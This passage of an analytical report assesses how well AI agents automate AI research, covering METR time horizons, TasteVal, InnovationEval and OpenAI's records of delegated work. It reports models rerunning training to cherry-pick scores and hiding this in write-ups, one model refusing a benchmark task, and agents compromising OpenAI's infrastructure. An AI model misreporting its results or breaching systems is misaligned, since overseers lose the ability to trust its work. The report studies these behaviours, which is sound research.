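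Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. So messiness lowered scores but did not slow progress, at least over the range of messiness that the suite covers. The messier half was still much cleaner than writing a paper. The messiness ratings are also subjective, and METR chose the factors behind them partly because it expected agents to find them hard.

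A smaller experiment tested the effect of knowing a project well. Contractors and METR staff fixed some of the same problems in an internal METR codebase, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the staff's times predicted. On this evidence, which comes from only a few problems, an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do work that would take someone who knows the code about 30 to 90 minutes. Most AI researchers work on code they know, so their estimates of how long a task takes aren't directly comparable to METR's.

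### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 compared automatic scoring with human judgment. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none could go into the project without further work.

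Only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a mistake in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The agent could therefore have saved time on these issues, but much less than a 38% success rate would suggest if every success were finished work.

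The result comes from one old model in a basic setup, and the two projects have unusually high standards. Much of the code in AI research runs once and needs little documentation, so an automatic score may be more accurate for that code than for a project with hundreds of contributors. But a mistake in the core function could be worse in research, because the wrong result it produces can look like a finding.

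The 18 issues come from METR's 2025 trial of how AI tools affected experienced programmers working on open-source projects. Early-2025 models slowed the programmers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. This was surprising because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks took about that long. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and finishing the work partly explains the slowdown. By automatic scoring, the agent did about as well on the 18 issues as on METR's own tasks of similar length, so the issues weren't unusually hard to program. Agents have since improved enough that the slowdown is out of date, but an automatic score can still overstate how much time an agent saves.

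### A flatter curve on tasks from other jobs

METR's curves fall steeply as tasks get longer, but the largest study of other work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found a much gentler decline. Its July 2026 results use 12,078 examples based on 6,648 O*NET tasks, drawn from a wider survey of over 20,000 examples. The study includes only tasks that involve text and in which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. Five of 41 models answered each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

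The models reached that standard 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues then fitted one logistic curve to their own ratings and another to METR's data. When a task takes people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 on the first curve and by 1.08 on the second. Starting from 60%, a tenfold increase in length therefore lowers success to about 53% on the O*NET tasks and about 34% on METR's.

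Computing occupations had a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the overall figure, so programming does not explain the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed METR's slope only to −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task may matter more. Many of METR's tasks have one correct result, so a single mistake can ruin an attempt, while a report for a manager can have several weaknesses and still be acceptable.

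The test setup may also have flattened the curve. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, although the average computing task took people 20 hours. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt performance on long tasks and made the curve steeper. But a rater reading a short answer may miss problems that would only appear when someone tried to use it, and long tasks leave more room for such problems. The flat curve is good evidence that METR's steep one doesn't apply to all work, but weaker evidence that models can complete 20-hour jobs.

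On a curve this flat, a time horizon is almost meaningless. With a slope of −0.27, the 80% horizon is more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 hours would have an 80% horizon of a few seconds. Small changes in success rates also produce large changes in horizons. The version Mertens and colleagues posted in March put the best models' 50% horizon in mid-2024 at three to four hours. The July results imply more than 40 hours for the same period, although the two versions' predicted success rates on a task of three or four hours differ by only about eight percentage points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success changes on tasks of a fixed length.

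AI research probably includes both work that is either right or wrong, such as writing a custom program for a graphics chip that must give the correct output, and work that can be done more or less well, such as planning next month's experiments. A single time horizon for all of this work would combine a steep curve with a flat one.

### Why the mix of tasks changes the horizon

Even if every curve were equally steep, an agent's horizon would still depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon on coding and a 30-minute horizon on judgment, both with the β of 0.6 used earlier. If 90% of the tasks at every length are coding, its overall horizon is about six and a half hours. If coding and judgment each make up half of the tasks at every length, its overall horizon falls to two hours.

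METR's suite is more like the first mix than the second. Agents' time horizon on a research job could be longer or shorter than on the suite, depending on how much of the job the suite leaves out and how good agents are at that work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### When the trend is still reliable

Defenders of the measure usually argue that the trend matters more than the level. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and an exponential curve explains at least 96% of the variation in between. The trend also changes little when people change the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but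 the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

A constant bias doesn't affect the growth rate. If an agent's horizon on AI research is always an eighth of its horizon on METR's suite, the research trend is three doublings behind but grows at the same rate. Three doublings would take about 13 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023. Kwa and colleagues therefore worry much less about constant errors than about errors in the doubling time, which can move an extrapolated date by years.

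This defense fails if the bias changes as agents improve. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the code. For the easiest fixes, they estimated about four minutes on average, but contractors who did the work took about 33. For fixes expected to take one to four hours, the estimates were nearly right. The contractors timed only six tasks, but such errors would make weak models' horizons much too short and leave stronger models' about right, so progress would look faster than it was. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

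METR's suite could have a similar problem. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, and that nobody outside METR has the data to check. The people who succeed at very long tasks may be unusually fast, in which case METR has underestimated those tasks' lengths and the true trend is steeper. The times for most of the longest tasks, which matter most for current models, are now estimates, and this could add more error.

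A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that people spend a lot of time on short tasks reading the instructions. In recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time doing this and working out how to submit an answer.

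The bias would also change if agents improved faster on METR's tasks than on the rest of AI research. They might, because automatically scored tasks are easier to use for training. If horizons doubled every four months on such tasks and every eight months on other research work, the ratio between the two horizons would grow eightfold in two years.

So far there is little evidence of such a gap in growth rates. Performance improved as fast on the messier half of the suite as on the cleaner half, and METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although the horizons were very different. But the messiness comparison ended in May 2025 and included no task as messy as writing a paper. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

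## Tests of experiment choice and open-ended research

A few research groups have tested agents on work that most benchmarks leave out, such as inventing a training method or deciding whether a result is sound. Their findings seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from how much of the research problem people had settled before the agent started. In October 2026, one group found that an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The same month, another group found that models with far more computing power couldn't come close to matching a method that people had recently invented.

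### Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort and computing power. Benchmarks such as RE-Bench test it together with coding, so a poor result could come from a bad idea or from a bug. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test reads the task, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results. The other agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without knowing whether its instructions come from a model or a person.

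The researcher can't see the code or run any of its own. A language model also checks each description and lets it through to the coding agent only if it leaves no research decisions open. Otherwise, a weak researcher could write "try something better" and get credit for the coding agent's ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another they didn't use. It provides about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin to 12 million in Zulu. The researcher selects 500 million tokens for training a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error on clean text, and every language counts equally. In the published example, the researcher first gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. The researcher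 then has to decide what to change, for example whether to filter out spam or try different shares.

Each run has one H100, with limits of 40 hours of computing time and 120 hours overall. The researcher can see how a submission scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set it never sees.

### How the efficiency figure works

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as efficiency with computing time. They compare a model's run with an expert's run on the same task and take the lower of the two final scores, s. The compute multiplier is then

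C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where C(s) is the number of GPU hours a run took to reach s. The run with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget of 40 hours.

| Hypothetical run | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finishes ahead, having passed the expert's final score at hour 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| The model finishes behind, and the expert passed its final score at hour 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |

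OpenAI's o1, for example, got a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the experts matched its final results after about 7% of the budget, or just under three hours.

Most models attempted each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn took the geometric mean of the multipliers, first across attempts and then across tasks, so a 4 and a 0.25 average out to 1. A model's multiplier stops rising once the model passes the expert's final score, so they compared recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If a model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier would be 2.2.

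### The comparison with experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same limits and coding agent as the models, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

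Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed a little less than half the experts' computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

The comparison favors people because it sets the best human attempt against a typical run by the model. But it may also put them at a disadvantage, because researchers normally read their own code and logs. Separating the two roles seems to hurt models little. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it worked through a separate coding agent. This check involved no people, so the separation could have hurt the experts more.

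The confidence interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. A model that was ten times as efficient as the experts on four tasks and half as efficient on the other four would score about 2.2 overall. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from seven. If every model and the experts are compared on those seven alone, its multiplier is 2.25.

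Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, measured on a scale where the expert's result is 1, has doubled every 14.6 months, and its growth has not accelerated.

These trends are compatible because late progress on a task is slow. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.96 after 10 hours and takes another 30 hours to reach 1. A model that scores 5% higher at every point will pass 1 by hour 10, a multiplier of at least 4. So a small gain in quality can produce a large gain in efficiency. The efficiency gain matters most if a lab is short of computing power, since the lab could run the same research program on less. It matters less if the lab needs a result that nobody can reach with current ideas.

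### What the tasks make easier

TasteVal's researcher always knows what counts as progress. To test how much this helps, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the scoring program or the data for checking submissions. The researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score as they worked, so the lower figures exaggerate how far the models would trail people under equal conditions. Without the score, both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly.

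Even when they could see the score, models were worse than the experts at judging whether a difference in scores was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to be fast and precise, which probably kept these habits from hurting the models' performance much.

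The models' winning ideas were mostly combinations of existing ones. Using Fable 5.0 to search the literature, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions followed a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combined published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contained a component with no precedent in the literature.

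None of the 540 experiments used an invented method, and neither did any of about 1,600 others from the most efficient runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time to invent a method, or the tasks may not need one. Either way, TasteVal can't show whether people are better than models at inventing methods.

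A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. A simple baseline guesses that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' errors were about halfway between the baseline's errors and the lowest possible given random variation between training runs. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that models will close 90% of this gap by October 2030, which is slow compared with the growth in efficiency.

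In TasteVal, people always supply the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Models saw 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. At its lowest reasoning effort, it agreed 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

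With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the higher figure is only weak evidence of skill. The benchmark measures agreement with the researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out both proposals in a pair to see which was more valuable. A model with better judgment than the researchers could therefore lose points for disagreeing with them.

### Inventing a training method

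*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a method as good as one that people have published but the model hasn't seen. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model practices on coding problems, standard reinforcement learning gives it one number per attempt, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, which doesn't show which part of the attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses the text of error messages and other comments, which it turns into much more detailed feedback without needing another model as a teacher.

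Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each for a new one that would score higher. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 75 times the TasteVal budget, and neither had internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar amounts of time, and counting only gains that came from the method itself, reduces the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques in the material Sol had. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5's share at 2%, effectively no improvement.

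Both models had raised their scores by rerunning almost identical training. Results vary by chance, so the best of ten runs will usually beat a single run of an equally good method. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up.

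The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, even though the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate. Either way, a person would have to check every result before using it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished its analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all, using a method based on part of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with poor results. None of the models matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

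The newer models' scores are hard to interpret. Astra remembered much of the answer, so its higher score isn't evidence that it is more inventive than Sol. The models' failure to match SDPO doesn't measure their inventiveness either. Owen and Bye read it as a sign that carrying out an idea is still difficult, and the run in which Fable 5 had the paper is the clearest evidence for that. Astra's and Fable 5.1's runs are weaker evidence, because those models were asked to develop something new rather than reproduce SDPO as accurately as possible. Because newer models may remember a method used in an earlier test, Epoch AI will need another unseen method for each new generation, and that method may be easier or harder to match than SDPO.

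Comparing models with one published success is also a hard test. People tried many training methods that never became papers, and Epoch AI picked one that worked. A typical team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. The 15% measures the models against a good human result, and without results from typical teams, it is unclear how they compare with an average researcher.

### Two unpublished research questions

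The SDPO task gave agents a score to beat, but Kirgis and colleagues set tasks without one. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data that a model for spreadsheet-like tables was built to handle.

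An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access. It was meant to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original papers' authors graded the result.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People stepped in to repair a fault in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators in Kirgis and colleagues' group had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

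The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked the personality traits by hand and used a small training set without much justification. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy and found no original positive contribution in the paper.

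Both reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were negative. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

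Feedback from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. One reviewer was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later considered most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the new experiments that the criticisms called for. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, and that developers could use such judgments for training. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

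Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. They dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted those claims, and they reported negative findings. An agent can therefore report its data honestly and still draw conclusions the data don't support.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents could produce an acceptable paper for 30% of such questions, they would still fail on both questions about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harder to please.

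The logs are more informative than the two grades because they show the same mistakes in both projects. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all of those mistakes again. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the failures, because the agents stopped exploring early and left money unspent, though a skilled person might not produce a NeurIPS paper in six days either.

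### Why the results differ

Opus 4.8 was tested in both TasteVal and Kirgis and colleagues' study. On TasteVal, its multiplier was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to that of the best experts. But experts rejected outright the papers it wrote on the two unpublished questions. Progress between models therefore can't fully explain the different results. The tests also leave different parts of the research to the agent.

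| Test | What people supplied | What the agent had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, data and a visible score | Experiments and their interpretation | The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |
| TasteVal without the score | A problem and training data | Also a way to measure progress | Efficiency fell by about half |
| InnovationEval | A goal, starting code and a method to beat | A new method | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
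| Kirgis and colleagues' study | A research question | Hypotheses, a standard of evidence and a paper | Two rejections |

The results get worse down the table, probably in part because the comparison gets tougher. TasteVal compares a model with experts working under the same limits, while the last two tests compare it with finished work that people had already judged worth submitting or publishing.

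Agents had trouble judging evidence in all three studies. Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether an improvement was noise, the InnovationEval models knowingly exploited noise, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study drew broad conclusions from small tests. On TasteVal, an accurate score on unseen data makes such mistakes matter less, because a model can be wrong about why something worked and still submit a good solution. They matter more in a research paper, where the explanation is what the paper reports. The 2.3-fold result is therefore good evidence about choosing experiments on a well-defined problem with a reliable score, but weak evidence about work in which someone has to decide what would count as an answer.

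How much this matters for AI research as a whole depends on how much of the work is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Much of the work on a training recipe may look like TasteVal, with a clear measure and many possible changes to try. The experts didn't need a new idea to do well there, and a company may not need one for many of its improvements.

### Epoch AI's own work

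In February 2026, Epoch AI took a less formal approach by giving agents work that its staff had already done. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, who helped write Epoch AI's task list, tried to automate his own job. He chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI to produce a result he could use.

For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The page worked but lacked features, and many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments from him, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems, which takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's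 browser agent transferred the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the website task by the end of 2026, a 5% chance at the article and a 10% chance at the copying. He found the copying tedious rather than difficult, but expected AI to master it later than the website. A benchmark designer looking for hard research tasks would probably not have included the copying.

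Ho's attempt was one person's judgment of three tasks, with little effort to get the best out of the models. Hong and colleagues say they expanded it into Epoch AI's later benchmark, the Epoch Automation Reports, a collection of regular Epoch tasks that they grade by the standards they apply to people. The benchmark has 11 tasks, which Epoch AI first gave to six models, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

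The best models' 65% average in October isn't directly comparable with the three failures in February, because the October rubric gave partial credit and Ho's standard did not. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

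## OpenAI's records of what researchers delegate to agents

Outside evaluators chose nearly all the tasks described so far. AI companies also have records of the everyday work their own researchers hand to agents, and OpenAI published analyses of its records on September 6 and November 18, 2026. The analyses show what agents do inside a leading company, but not what share of a researcher's job that work makes up.

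OpenAI had a stake in the results. In September, it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But both reports contain figures that reflect poorly on agents.

### What OpenAI counted

The records come from coding agents, such as OpenAI's own Codex. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most of this group's use of coding agents but not all, because the tools change quickly. An average over the group combines several jobs, and a manager's requests to an agent are probably very different from an engineer's.

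For the September report, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six categories on Epoch AI's list, from Decide to Communicate, and measured it in tokens. A session that produces 100,000 tokens therefore counts a hundred times as much as one that produces 1,000, regardless of which was more useful. The measure also leaves out what the agent reads, so a session in which it goes through a week of logs and answers "the learning rate is too high" counts for very little.

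The November report adds a different classification, under the heading "Where researchers allocate their time". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI classified contributions by research area and tallied them in workweeks, as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort rather than a full count of time worked. Contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any area. OpenAI linked this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

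Research areas can't replace Epoch AI's categories, because a workweek on alignment includes coding, monitoring and decisions, just as a workweek on pre-training does. The November report also gives success rates for some kinds of task, such as monitoring training runs. These tasks resemble entries on Epoch AI's list, but OpenAI may not have used the list again.

### The mix of delegated work

In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated agent output. OpenAI found that by August output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the total.

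The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) gives figures for eight categories, which total 539,400 tokens per researcher per day. The last column of the table shows each category's share.

| Category | Tokens per researcher per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and infrastructure code | 198,200 | 37% |
| Technical help and review | 158,800 | 29% |
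| Launching, monitoring and debugging runs | 133,100 | 25% |
| Analyzing experiment results | 40,200 | 7% |
| Planning research and experiments | 5,100 | 0.9% |
| Deciding what to focus on | 2,300 | 0.4% |
| Computing and staffing decisions | 1,500 | 0.3% |
| Deciding whether to continue or stop work | 200 | 0.04% |

The article doesn't make clear whether these figures are levels in early August or increases since late January. It calls the largest ones "jumps", but its wording for the smaller ones suggests levels.

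Even if the figures are increases, the three kinds of decision are very unlikely to have reached 5% of output in August. They would have needed at least 24,000 tokens a day in January, six times what they gained afterward, but the median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January, and code dominated the output. Code's share is less certain. If the figures are increases, it was probably above 37% in August, since code started from the highest base.

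The eight categories also leave out parts of Epoch AI's list, such as preparing datasets and operating hardware. Counting any output from that work would lower all the shares in the table.

The table may also not show researchers' normal mix of work, because early August was an unusual time at OpenAI. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions, and teams had to rearrange their workflows. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. Researchers may have needed more technical help than usual in this period and launched fewer training runs.

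The "technical help" category is also very generic, and Bick and colleagues (August 2026) found that measures based on chat logs assign too much use to generic activities. If a researcher pastes in an error message, the log may not show whether they were building a tool, fixing a training run or trying to explain a strange result. This overcounting may be smaller in OpenAI's records than in ordinary chat logs, because a coding agent opens files and runs programs, which leaves more evidence of what the work was for.

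Even a small classification error would noticeably change the shares of rare categories. If a tenth of the tokens under technical help belonged under decisions, the share for decisions would rise from 0.7% to 3.7%. That would still be a small part of what agents do, but about five times the share in the table.

The growth in technical help itself is easier to believe, because people's behavior also changed, and that evidence doesn't depend on how a classifier labels logs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance declined in 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

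### How often agents succeed

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and its main chart omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths.

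Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The omitted cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Judging whether an analysis was sound is harder than checking whether a script ran, so the tasks with clear outcomes probably resemble benchmark tasks more than delegated work as a whole does.

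OpenAI's estimates of human time may also be wrong, as annotators' estimates were for the easiest fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Similar errors would put some tasks in the wrong group and make the comparison between short and long tasks less reliable.

The November report gives success rates without human intervention, which EconoTimes lists for two lengths of task.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
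|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the figures aren't a continuation of the trend in the September report. The definition of success is also stricter, excluding tasks in which a person had to step in. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that proportion held in March, when 13% of such tasks succeeded without help, more than 26% succeeded with or without help.

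A researcher might intervene to correct a serious mistake, to answer a question, or because they have changed their mind about what they want. A request that would be clear to a longtime colleague may also leave out something an agent needs to know. Benchmarks avoid such interruptions by giving complete instructions in advance, so part of the gap between benchmark scores and these success rates may come from the requests rather than the agents.

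Success varied even more by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate. But the 75% includes any tasks that agents completed with help, and inference code is only one part of the "core software engineering" in the article's headline.

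The 79% success rate alone doesn't show how many faults the agents caught or how many false alarms they raised. If nine in ten training runs are healthy, an agent that never raises an alarm will judge 90% of runs correctly but miss every fault. A missed fault in a large run can do far more damage than a false alarm.

### A rough time horizon for delegated work

The success rates for the two task lengths allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's through both points reaches 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This implies that the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the 131 days that METR measured on its own suite for models since 2023.

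OpenAI's horizons are much shorter than METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because OpenAI's figures exclude any success that involved an intervention. The two sets of estimates may also assume people who know the code to different degrees. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff on the staff's own code, and dividing 12 hours by those factors gives between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours, a range that includes the October figure. So if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the two sets of results may be compatible.

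The calculation uses two points for each month and assumes that the kinds of task stayed the same. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

Such a change could produce the whole improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and don't improve. If routine tasks rise from 22% of what researchers delegate to 60%, the success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as OpenAI reported. The gain would come entirely from researchers learning what to delegate, which is still useful to the company.

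The success rate can also understate progress, because researchers who see agents succeed may start giving them harder work, which lowers the rate. OpenAI says researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time, which is some evidence for this. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the increase in length but not for the shift to high-level work, because a three-hour task that calls for judgment is in the same group as one that doesn't.

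### Why tokens are a poor measure of the job

OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents far faster than their jobs could have changed. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. In October, the median was $2,400, up 62% from September alone. Emberson describes a similar rate of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 in mid-August to $23,000 in October.

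Some of this increase may have had little to do with how much work people delegated. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's possible explanations include a shift to more expensive models and changes in how models and the software around them behave. An agent that fails three times before succeeding may also use four times as many tokens as one that succeeds immediately. If tasks were weighted by tokens, those that are hardest for agents could therefore look like the biggest parts of the job.

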